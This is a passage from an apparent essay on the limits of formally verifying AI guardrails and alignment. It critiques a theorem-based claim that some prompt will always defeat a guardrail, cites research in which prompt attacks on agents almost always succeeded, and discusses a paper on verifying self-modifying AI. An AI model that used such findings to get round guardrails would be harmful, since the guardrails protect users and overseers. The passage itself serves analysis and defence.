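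The unprovable statement is about the length of a computer program, and it can be true of a prompt whether or not that prompt gets past a guardrail. For example, the theorem applies even to a filter that blocks every prompt. The theorem alone therefore doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some prompt will always defeat the guardrails. Plenty of practical evidence supports that conclusion, though, including research he cites in which prompt attacks on agents succeeded almost every time.

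The proof also has no update rule and doesn't model the passage of time. It applies equally to a frozen agent, so it can't show whether or how quickly learning makes a test result out of date. NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating guardrails against them and preparing to recover quickly. These steps are sensible for agents that learn, but each new guardrail also changes the system and should pass a release gate.

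*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) represents self-modification as a rule that turns one program into the next, and argues that the limits on verifying a fixed system also apply to verifying that the rule preserves safety. Results of this type rule out a single method that works for every possible system, but they still allow proofs about a particular, restricted one. For example, if an assistant can learn only suppliers' phone numbers, and its payment software never reads them, a developer can show that this learning won't change any payment.
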